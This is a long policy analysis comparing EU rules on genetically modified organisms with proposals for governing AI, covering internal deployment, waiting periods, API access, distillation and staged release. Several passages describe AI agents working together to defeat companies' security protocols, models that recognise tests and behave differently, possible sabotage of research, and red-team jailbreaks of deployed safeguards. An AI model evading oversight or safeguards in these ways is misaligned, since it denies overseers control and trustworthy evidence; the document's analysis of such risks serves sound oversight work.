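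Contained use was on a different scale from deliberate release, with about 10,400 notifications in the five years to June 2014. The contrast is clearest for modified animals. In 2006, 2010 and 2015, the EU approved three medicines made in the milk or eggs of modified goats, rabbits and chickens, each time before the United States did. But nobody has ever applied to sell a modified farm animal as food in the EU.

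The value of the missing crops is harder to estimate. Lubieniechi and colleagues cite an estimate that modified crops have earned farmers an extra $261 billion worldwide since 1996. But much of that came from soya and cotton, which few European farmers grow, so the figure says little about Europe's loss. Both papers also report that the EU's share of global agricultural research spending fell from a third in 1995 to under 8% about two decades later. The source for this is an industry web page about chemical crop protection, a sector with its own regulatory troubles, so the decline is poor evidence about the effect of GMO law.

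Their argument about who can afford approval is stronger. Lubieniechi and colleagues put the cost of getting a modified crop approved for commercial production at more than $100 million, though the regulatory share is probably smaller because the industry survey they cite also covers research and development. Still, multinational companies developed 89% of the plants approved in Canada, and public breeders developed only one. Canada regulates by trait and approves far more crops than Europe, so high costs can shut out small developers even under rules the critics prefer.

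### Law, protest and supermarkets

The EU's first release directive was in force through most of the 1990s, when field trials were increasing, and the stricter one replaced it only in October 2002, after the steepest fall in trials. These dates fit badly with critics' view that the EU's strict, technique-based release law largely explains the gap between Europe and North America. Public opinion had changed between the two directives. Lubieniechi and colleagues themselves attribute both the public's concern and the tougher rules to a run of food safety failures in the late 1990s, followed by aggressive environmental campaigns. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about lessons for AI protest, likewise credits protesters with bringing about the moratorium.

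Retailers also withdrew modified foods, though no law required them to. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled purée of modified tomatoes in 1996, and it sold well. By 1999 they had dropped it and were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products. A developer who expects no shop to stock a product has little reason to run a field trial, even if a permit is easy to get.

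The EU did not let member states opt out of growing modified crops until 2015, so the opt-outs cannot have started the decline. Seventeen member states and parts of two others quickly opted out, which probably ended any remaining hope of a large European market for new modified seed.

Spain does not fit any simple account of what the rules did. Its farmers have grown insect-resistant maize for more than 25 years under the same directives as France and Germany. They have a serious pest that the maize resists, and most of the harvest goes to animal feed, where shoppers do not see it. In the United States, Monsanto gave up on herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, largely because foreign buyers did not want it, although no regulator had refused it. When a farmer in Oregon found some of that wheat growing in a field in 2013, Japan and South Korea temporarily stopped buying wheat from the region.

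Ludlow and colleagues compare countries inside and outside the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on trade in living modified organisms. Five of six countries outside it grew modified crops by 2019, against 19 of 49 inside it. They accept that this does not prove causation. Growing modified crops may well have influenced whether countries joined, since large exporters of these crops had good reason to stay out of a treaty that could restrict their trade.

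The law still mattered, because it gave opponents repeated chances to block approvals. An EU approval needs the votes of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, and each new crop requires another vote. The United States holds no such vote, and USDA could refuse a crop only if it was a plant pest. By 2018 it had received 127 petitions to lift restrictions and had refused none. Public opposition probably started Europe's standstill, and the voting procedure prolonged it. If the public had been less worried, more crops would have been approved under the same procedure. Without the vote, public opposition might still have led supermarkets to keep the food off their shelves.

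### Whether few harms mean that the rules worked

Critics think the evidence now justifies much lighter rules. They object that regulators ask for more proof each decade even though the risk they fear has not appeared. Ludlow and colleagues count 4,485 official risk assessments of modified crops by the end of 2019, and more than a thousand scientific papers. They say every credible assessment found the same level of risk as for conventional crops. In 2016 a panel of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional foods.

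Before most of that evidence existed, Applegate (2001) observed in *The Prometheus Principle* that modified crops had met visceral opposition without causing any serious injury, while nuclear power and toxic chemicals stayed in wide use after real disasters. Applegate nevertheless defends precaution as a way to act against serious dangers while they are still uncertain.

The two sides define precaution differently. Among the critics, Lubieniechi and colleagues define precaution-based regulation as refusing approval whenever nobody can guarantee zero risk. Applegate starts from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which concerns threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures against them. The EU has approved many imports without a guarantee of zero risk, which suggests that the critics' definition does not describe how European law works in practice, whatever one thinks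 of the EU's record on cultivation.

Defenders can also reply that successful screening would produce a good record among approved crops. Screening clearly worked in at least one case. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed, then dropped the project when tests showed that people with nut allergies would react to the protein. But Pioneer found this through allergy testing, so the case does not show that the rest of the European procedure, with its repeated votes and open-ended pauses, prevented anything.

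The unauthorised releases give the critics some support, because those plants got out without full approval and still did no known harm. That support is weaker than it first appears, because GAO noted that the plants in four of its six cases closely resembled ones that regulators had already reviewed. The clear exception was ProdiGene's vaccine maize, which USDA caught before it reached anyone's food. Mallory-Smith makes a similar point about the bentgrass. Glyphosate resistance helps a wild plant only where people spray, while tolerance of drought, salt or heat could help it almost anywhere. The record is therefore good evidence for easing the rules on familiar traits in familiar crops, but much weaker evidence about new kinds of trait.

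### The dispute as a warning for AI policy

Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms*, subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", describes GMOs in terms that would fit AI almost unchanged. American public and private investment had produced a long-awaited technology of enormous promise. Most scientists and policy elites thought it safe, but some commentators warned of planet-wide catastrophe, and science fiction had portrayed it as a villain for years. If the parallel holds, AI developers should not expect expert confidence to persuade the public, since it did not do so for modified crops even though no injury had been proven. *Go Mobilize* uses the same history to encourage AI protesters, because opponents of modified crops won in Europe against powerful companies without a clear disaster to cite.

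Both uses of the GM crop history suggest that the design of a release procedure for AI models would matter as much as its technical standard. If politicians had to vote on every open-weight release, they could delay one for years without showing that the model was dangerous, as happened with crops. A technical body working to fixed deadlines would be faster, but its approvals would last only if the public trusted it enough. The case against European crop rules also rests partly on some thirty years of cultivation without proven harm to health. AI developers asking for lighter rules have no comparable record.

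## Internal use of AI models treated as contained use

European law regulates a modified microbe before anyone outside the laboratory receives it, even if nobody ever does. AI law mostly applies later, when a developer offers a model to customers, and by then the developer's staff may have been using it for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Regulators could cover this earlier period by treating a developer's own use of a model as contained use. The idea works fairly well for protecting the model's weights but much less well for controlling what the model does.

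### Precedents for regulating before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) looks at how other industries handle dangerous products before they go on sale. It starts with seven fields and concentrates on three in which harm could spread fast and would be hard to undo. The rules it examines for those three are all American, and GMO law is not among the fields it lists.

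- **Dangerous pathogens and toxins.** Nobody may possess certain agents, such as Ebola virus, without registering with the health department. Applicants submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and undergo a security check.
- **New chemicals.** A manufacturer that makes small quantities purely for research must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may be exposed. To try the chemical on a test market, it must persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people who will receive it.
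- **New pesticides.** A manufacturer needs an experimental use permit, and has to submit appropriate earlier test results on toxicity and environmental effects. The ice-minus bacteria needed this kind of permit.

Stix and colleagues based their recommendations for AI on these rules. Before using a highly advanced model internally, developers would test it, particularly for scheming (covertly pursuing goals they did not intend). They would decide which staff may use the model and for what, an idea taken from the cap on the number of people in a test market. An internal board would oversee these decisions, selected government agencies would see the test results, and developers and governments would draw up emergency plans together.

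These recommendations are milder than the precedents. In each of the three industries, a public agency can refuse permission. Stix and colleagues instead address their proposals to the companies, which would have to act only when a model met some trigger condition, and they leave government intervention outside the scope of their report. Contained-use law would add an authority that can overrule the developer.

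*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains why mere possession of a model should matter. Testing just before sale makes sense for products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model creates other dangers earlier. Thieves may take the weights, staff may misuse the model, or the model may pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research. A developer can end the last two dangers by no longer using the model, but theft remains possible as long as the weights exist. METR therefore asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure its weights before building stronger models, and, at the very least, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

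METR published this in January 2025, when the evidence for unintended goals came mainly from experiments. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed in September 2026, cites revelations that AI agents worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols.

### What present law requires

The EU AI Act does not state whether it covers internal use. Pistillo gives arguments on both sides. Many of these depend on the difference between an AI model and an AI system, which combines a model with other parts such as an interface and access to tools.

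The case that the Act covers AI systems used internally is fairly strong. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use". The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use a system under their own authority, and organisations elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A Californian developer might therefore come under the Act by giving its Paris office an internal coding assistant, or perhaps just by sending that office the assistant's research results.

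It is harder to show that the AI Act covers models used only internally. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk falls on providers of certain general-purpose models, and for models Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. On a plain reading, a developer that keeps a model to itself hasn't placed it on the market. Pistillo responds by citing Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers usually do this, since a model without tools is of limited use to their staff.

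The same recital also contains the best counter-argument, because it excludes a developer's own model from the duties if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exclusion only in a footnote. A developer that uses a model only to help design the next one could rely on it, and the regulator would have to answer that the next model is itself a product. The Commission's guidelines give the regulator some support, because they list some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market. But recitals carry less weight than articles. Pistillo uses that rule to dismiss a broad reading of a different recital, even though the main argument for covering internal models also rests on a recital.

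Two exemptions narrow the Act further. The first, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. To distinguish the two, Pistillo suggests using EU chemicals law as a guide. It treats research more lightly if the work takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year. By that standard, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, while one that makes commercial models cheaper to train would not. The reasoning is similar to that of contained use, since the lighter treatment depends partly on confining the work.

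Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, leaves open how much of training the exemption covers. A GMO laboratory has no such exemption, because its duties begin before it makes the organism. If the Act covers a model, as it will once the model goes on sale, the developer must address systemic risk during development too. The clearest gap is therefore a powerful model that the developer never sells.

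The EU amended the Act in 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes include later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office. None of these settles the question of internal use.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, by default every three months. A European laboratory also sends its authority a summary for class 2 work, but SB 53 doesn't let the state make a developer wait before using a model internally.

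The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Much that could go wrong inside a developer falls below that threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the law after the governor vetoed a broader bill, called this a mistake.

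In September 2026 California's governor signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, sets out next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements are considerably weaker than the written consent a laboratory needs for class 3 work.

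### Waiting before use

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a proposal that came closer to the GMO procedure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for frontier AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally.

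The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Earlier that month, annawang (2026) proposed a broader wait in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The developer would file a fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor, and for a set number of days could use the model only for safety testing.

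| | GMO work in class 3 | Amodei | annawang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 90 days on new premises, up to 45 for later work | 60 to 90 days | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 |
| Starts when | The user notifies the authority | Training ends | The developer files the fingerprint |
| What has to wait | The work itself | Use of the model to improve later models | All internal use except safety testing |
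| Ends when | The authority consents in writing | The period runs out | The period runs out, at the earliest |

The waits are similar in length but have different purposes. A laboratory waits so that officials can read its dossier, and a poor dossier prolongs the wait because officials' questions pause the review period. A fixed wait ends on the same day however thorough the developer's tests were, but it is easier to enforce and doesn't need an agency with enough experts to judge a frontier model in 90 days. Amodei would also have separate requirements for testing and auditing, so the wait would not be the only safeguard.

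Amodei mainly wants to slow a loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

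That is a serious criticism if the wait is meant to slow things down. But even if it delayed nothing, the wait could be worth having because it gives time to check a model, provided that someone does the checks and can act on a bad result.

Anthropic has also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, partly to protect the weights better. Constantin reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress. This looks more like contained use, because a laboratory also has to have its barriers ready before it makes a dangerous organism. Unlike a laboratory, though, Anthropic decides for itself when its barriers are good enough.

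### A hypothetical model under the contained-use rules

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with ten times the computing power it used for its last one. Staff will use the model to write software and do AI research. No government has applied the contained-use procedure to AI, but it could work roughly like this.

The developer would classify the work, and an authority could change the class. Before training, the developer would have to base the class on test results from its previous model and on the planned amount of computing. It would then test the new model at intervals during training and again at the end, and correct the class if necessary. If the class was in doubt, the stricter barriers would apply.

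As in a laboratory, the class would belong to the activity. The same model might be in class 2 while it answers questions on an isolated machine, and in class 3 once it can change the developer's own training code. The four classes might look like this:

| Class | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office work with a model no more capable than ones anybody can download | Notify the data centre once and keep records |
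| 2 | Staff use of a more capable model in which tests found no dangerous abilities | Notify; wait 45 days the first time |
| 3 | Work with a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, or that can change the developer's training code | Wait for written consent |
| 4 | Use of a model that could build its own successors with little human help | Wait for written consent, with the strictest barriers |

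The notification would identify the exact weights and give the test results, the tools the model can use, the number of staff with access, the barriers and the emergency plan. The developer would have to notify officials again if it gave the model important new tools, even if the weights stayed the same. The rule against keeping containment measures confidential would need an exception, because a full public description of how a developer guards its weights could help someone steal them.

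One set of barriers would protect the model's weights and could include encryption, a short list of people who may copy them, and a limit on how much data can leave the servers. Another would restrict what the model does, through isolated networks, narrow permissions, monitoring software and human approval for risky steps.

Training a model to refuse dangerous tasks would be a bit like disabling a laboratory strain, and might justify a lower class if the developer could show that the training holds. The statistics would be the same as for escape rates. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. An agent that carries out a million similar tasks a day could then fail about 300 times a day. The test result may also be too favourable because some models, unlike bacteria, can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

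### Safety levels without known parents

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. The policy distinguished containment risks, which come from possessing a powerful model, from deployment risks, which come from using it. It counted misuse by the company's own staff as a deployment risk. GMO law, by contrast, treats both possessing and using an organism as contained use as long as the containment barriers hold.

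The two kinds of level also rest on different evidence. A laboratory that modifies the tuberculosis bacterium can look up the unmodified bacterium's risk group before buying any equipment, and doctors have studied the disease for generations. AI developers have no equivalent list to consult. The previous model is roughly comparable to the unmodified bacterium, but the new one may have been trained from scratch on different data, and nobody has decades of case reports on either model.

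The developer has to measure the hazard but can do so properly only once the model exists, when a thief could already take it. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to limit this problem by requiring tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. The policy left its fourth safety level to be defined later because the company did not yet know what such a model would look like, whereas a laboratory can plan a class 4 room years ahead.

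METR's advice to forecast abilities before training would help, but a forecast that is too low would leave the model behind barriers that are too weak. Assigning a provisional class with a margin would be more cautious, because the developer would then protect an untested model as if it were somewhat more dangerous than forecast. Margins cost money and slow research, and developers would argue about their size just as laboratories argue about attenuated viruses. Developers would also have a stronger reason than most laboratories to choose the lower class, since even a few weeks' delay matters in their market.

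### Where the containment test fails

The larger difficulty, which better forecasts would not solve, is the model's contact with the outside world. A bacterium can do its whole job inside a flask, but an internal model is useful largely because its work leaves the server. It searches the internet, runs experiments and writes code that ends up in products. Stix and colleagues noted that Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, and the share has grown since. If a model puts a flaw into that code, by mistake or otherwise, the flaw can reach customers who have never had access to the model.

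A regulator could respond by judging containment only by whether the weights are secure. Internal use would then qualify as contained whenever the developer's security was good, but this would do little about two of the dangers METR identifies, misuse by staff and a model with unintended goals. The regulator could instead take the wording seriously and judge containment by the model's contact with the world. Then only work in a sealed test environment would clearly qualify. An agent with an internet connection would not qualify, and neither would a coding assistant whose output goes into live products.

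Reviewing a model's output before it leaves can't ensure containment, because no filter can reliably separate harmful code from harmless code. Laboratories can filter their exhaust air because an air filter catches bacteria whatever they are doing. People can review a small amount of code carefully, but not the volume produced once models write most of it, and a second model that reviews the first may share its faults.

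Laboratory barriers are also designed for organisms that don't look for a way out, although microbes can evolve past them. The agents described in California's executive order had worked to defeat the protocols meant to restrain them. Because such agents can search for gaps in a barrier, past tests are weaker evidence of safety than they would be for a strain of *E. coli*.

Using AI models for AI research poses a problem that has no counterpart in GMO law, because a bacterium does not help design the next strain. The contained-use rules would require a separate assessment for each new model, but the tests may miss faults that its predecessor introduced. Amodei's waiting period at least addresses this use directly.

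The legal line between contained use and release should therefore probably fall within the company's own uses of a model. Storage, training and sealed testing fit the contained-use rules well enough. Once a model acts on live systems, the developer should have to carry out an assessment more like the one for a field trial, which looks at what the organism will do in a particular place. Using the model to change the company's training code and using it to draft emails would then count as separate releases with different risks, even though no outsider receives the model in either case.

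### The gap between developers and the public

GMO law puts lighter duties on contained use than on release, but seed companies still have little reason to keep a crop contained indefinitely, because they earn almost nothing from plants they don't sell. AI developers, however, can gain a great deal from an unsold model by using it to speed up their own research. Lighter rules for internal use would therefore reward developers for not releasing their best models.

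Stix and colleagues expected companies to have reasons to keep their models secret and use them internally. A company that is ahead can use its AI to get further ahead, and rivals have less to copy if the model stays secret. They worried that a company could build up great economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. METR objects that secret development exposes the public to risks without its knowledge or consent.

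According to AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports a waiting period before a model helps train its successor, but to deal with the gap he would start that period only when the public gets the model. Releasing a powerful model is risky because users may get round its safeguards. Patel considers using the model to build a stronger one riskier still, so he thinks a developer that does not trust a model enough to release it should not use it to build a stronger one.

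This would reverse the step-by-step principle, under which an organism is tested in containment before it is released outdoors. It would also measure different kinds of risk on a single scale. A model that can provide dangerous information about pathogens might be unsafe for the public but fairly safe with twenty trusted researchers. Another might be harmless to customers but tend to sabotage research on its successors, and months of public use might never reveal this. However, Patel's rule would remove the incentive for secrecy, which a contained-use permit would not.

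Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. The Straits Times reports that it also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so its staff's access has been limited too. But if staff resume using new models while general release remains paused, the company will pull further ahead of everyone else because of the pause rather than secrecy.

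The publicity rules in contained-use law offer a partial remedy. Under similar rules, a developer would have to disclose that it was using, say, a class 3 model for AI research, and what effects it expected, but it would keep the weights secured. Stix and colleagues would give such information to selected staff and government agencies, while METR wants the public to have more of it. Either way, outsiders would learn roughly how far ahead the internal models were, but they still could not use them, even to defend their own systems.

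## API access treated as selling the products of a contained organism

At first sight, API access is neither contained use nor deliberate release. The provider keeps the weights on guarded servers, as a laboratory keeps a strain in a freezer. But contained use is supposed to limit contact with the public, and the public uses these models every day. API access isn't a release either, because nobody outside receives anything that can run without the provider.

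The closest match to API access in biotechnology is a factory that uses genetically modified microbes to make insulin, vitamins for animal feed or enzymes for baking. The microbes are in contained use, while the product is sold to anyone who pays. European food-safety assessors have a test for whether the factory has kept the microbes separate from the product.

### What the assessors look for

Most vitamin B2, or riboflavin, now comes from modified microbes, often *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium. According to *Use of next generation sequencing data to develop a qPCR method*, one common technique is to give the bacterium extra copies of its own riboflavin genes, with a genetic switch that keeps them on. The factory then has to separate the vitamin from the bacteria. *EFSA statement on the risk posed to humans by a vitamin B2* (2019) explains that a manufacturer without an authorisation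 under the GMO food and feed regulation may sell the vitamin only if it contains no living cells or recombinant DNA from the modified strain.

*Guidance on the characterisation of microorganisms in support of the risk assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) sets out EFSA's current test. The manufacturer takes at least nine samples from at least three batches, normally from the full-scale factory process. To find living cells, technicians spread the samples on a growth medium and wait at least twice as long as usual, because cells damaged by processing may recover slowly. They also add a few living cells to samples from at least one batch to show that the method would detect them. To find DNA, they use PCR, a technique that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect.

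The DNA test must be able to detect 10 nanograms of DNA per gram of product. That is roughly the DNA of two million *B. subtilis* cells, so a product can pass and still contain traces.

In safety evaluations of food enzymes, the function of any DNA left in the product has mattered more to assessors than whether anyone had engineered it. *Safety evaluation of the food enzyme endo‐1,4‐β‐xylanase* describes a typical pass, with no living cells and no detectable DNA in three batches. In *Safety evaluation of the food enzyme α‐amylase*, tests found recombinant DNA in two of three batches, but the assessors raised no concern because the strain qualified for a presumption of safety. In *Revised safety evaluation of the food enzyme triacylglycerol lipase*, they judged an enzyme from an unmodified bacterium to be a risk because it contained DNA for antibiotic resistance.

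### Living bacteria in vitamin B2

In July 2014, Germany found a live, genetically modified strain of *B. subtilis* in a vitamin B2 feed additive from China. The EU had never authorised the strain, and an alert went out to other member states that September, according to *Genome Sequence of EU-Unauthorized Genetically Modified Bacillus subtilis Strain 2014-3557 Overproducing Riboflavin*.

Earlier that year EFSA had found no safety concern about the genetic modification of KCCM-10445, a strain used to make a vitamin B2 product. It relied on the applicant's tests of three batches of the product, which had found neither the strain nor its DNA. An official German laboratory later tested the reference samples that an EU laboratory held for every vitamin B2 dossier under review. Only the samples of the KCCM-10445 product were contaminated.

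Rychen, Aquilina and colleagues (2018) report in *Safety of vitamin B2 (80%) as riboflavin produced by Bacillus subtilis KCCM‐10445* that both batches the German laboratory tested contained living *B. subtilis*, about 550 cells per gram in the first and about 220,000 in the second. Genetic tests matched four of five colonies from the first batch to the production strain but none from the second, so the heavier contamination probably came from somewhere else. Both batches contained DNA from the production strain, which carried four antibiotic-resistance genes, three of them added by engineers. EFSA now concluded that the product posed a risk.

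The applicant had tested different batches, so its results may well have been correct for those. EFSA could not know that other batches differed until an official laboratory tested its own samples.

In October 2018 Belgium reported recombinant DNA in another vitamin B2 from China. The Commission asked governments to withdraw the affected products, but animals had already eaten some of the feed. EFSA could not estimate the risk to people. A resistance gene would have to survive in the feed, pass into other bacteria and reach one that infects humans, and nobody had data on how likely each step was. The tests had also not shown whether the vitamin contained an intact gene.

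### What the provider keeps

In the AI version of this arrangement, the weights correspond to the strain in the tank and the model's answers to the vitamin. An API provider has more control than a vitamin factory because it can inspect each request before answering it. OpenAI (2024) said it offered its GPT-3 model through an API in 2020 partly because it could then change access if harmful uses appeared. It later worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had held the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes self-hosted models as hard or impossible to monitor.

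Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale in June 2026, has several such controls. Smaller AI systems called classifiers flag requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to improve its handling of malicious use, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

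### Distillation

EFSA tests for DNA as well as living cells because bacteria can take up loose DNA and gain resistance from it. A model's answers can pass on its abilities in a similar way, through distillation. Someone sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. The second model acquires some of the first one's skill without anyone copying the weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

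The clearest measurements of this come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it reported training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its own reasoning model, R1. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. One of these distilled models, with about a twentieth as many weights, scored 72.6%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, scored only 47%. Solaiman and colleagues note that the distilled versions can run on a single graphics processor, and small ones on a personal computer.

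DeepSeek's conditions were favourable because it could see all of R1's reasoning, and because mathematical answers are easy to check. An outsider has to collect a model's answers through an API whose owner is trying to prevent this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment, but only about 670 exchanges per account, which could look like a busy customer's normal use.

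The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that it makes training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. The agencies may be right, but a count of exchanges shows only how much left the API, not how much a model trained on them learned.

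Blocking suspicious accounts would not prevent every form of distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that it is harder to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model. The provider may have served only legitimate customers in those conversations.

The factory comparison is weaker for distillation. Bacterial DNA in a vitamin is an impurity that better purification removes without harming the vitamin, whereas distillation copies the ability that customers are paying for. A provider can hide the model's reasoning, limit heavy users and refuse suspicious ones, but it can't remove that ability from the answers and still have a product to sell. Anthropic also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a copy may be less capable than the original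 and still more dangerous in some hands.

A regulator could still borrow from EFSA's approach. An independent laboratory could try to distil a new model through the ordinary API, on a fixed budget, and measure how well the copy performs dangerous tasks. As with the enzymes, the assessment should depend on which abilities the copy acquires, since the ability to help design a pathogen matters much more than the ability to write good marketing emails.

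### Products that act

An AI agent run through an API chooses its own next step, unlike a vitamin, which has no effect until someone eats it, or an enzyme, which speeds up a particular kind of reaction until it breaks down. Google Cloud advertises Fable 5 as able to work for days at a time, planning in stages and handing tasks to other agents. As with internal use, securing the weights does not control what such an agent does on other systems, which in this case belong to customers.

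EFSA's guidance has a category, the "active agent", that fits AI agents better. An active agent is a microbe that is itself used alive, whereas a "production strain" is removed from the product at the factory. An antibiotic-resistance gene is generally a risk in an active agent, because exposure is expected, but need not be one in a production strain if no cells or DNA remain in the product. Genetically modified active agents also need an environmental risk assessment.

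The same AI model can be used in both ways. When it translates a letter, the customer receives only text, and the production-strain approach is probably enough. When it runs a company's servers, it works more like an active agent, and the provider should have to assess what it could do in that setting. Bennekou and colleagues also want assessors to consider indirect routes, such as manure that carries a feed bacterium to fields. For an AI agent, the code it writes is one such route.

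An AI agent that runs through an API is much easier to stop than a modified bacterium released in a field. Each step requires another request to the provider's servers, so the agent stops if the provider stops answering, much as a strain dies without a nutrient that only its maker supplies. The changes the agent has already made remain. Filtering requests is less dependable than cutting off access, because an attacker can divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

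### Opening access in stages

Developers' staged release of AI models resembles the experimental release of modified organisms. In 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2, watched for misuse, and released the full model's weights after finding no significant problem. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists compulsory staged release among the government's options.

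In 2026 Anthropic opened its most capable models in stages:

| Date | Who got access | Checks beforehand | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff, to an early Claude Mythos Preview | A 24-hour internal review | Anthropic |
| 7 April | Selected partners, to Mythos Preview | In-house tests; outside testers, including government bodies | Anthropic |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; selected partners, to Mythos 5 | Attempts by the US and UK governments and others to break the safeguards | Anthropic |
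| 1 July | The public again, to Fable 5 | A new classifier, tested by US government researchers | The US government, by lifting an order; then Anthropic |

Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

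Anthropic reported that the model used in Glasswing had identified thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, which gave defenders a chance to repair them before similar models reached the public. A field trial of maize cannot prepare the surrounding fields for the crop in the same way.

Glasswing was weaker evidence that a public release would be safe. The partners were defenders with good reason to follow the rules, so their use showed little about how criminals would attack the safeguards. Fable 5 was also a new model, so results from Mythos Preview were only indirect evidence about it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The case for general release depended on the new safeguards, so the most relevant tests were attempts to break them.

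According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours on such attempts. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK institute found a narrower one within a few hours. SC Media reports that after about two days the institute had extended the technique to multi-step malicious tasks, though it did not get the model to complete long ones. The institute said these were interim results from a compressed testing window and warned against using the time taken to measure the strength of the safeguards.

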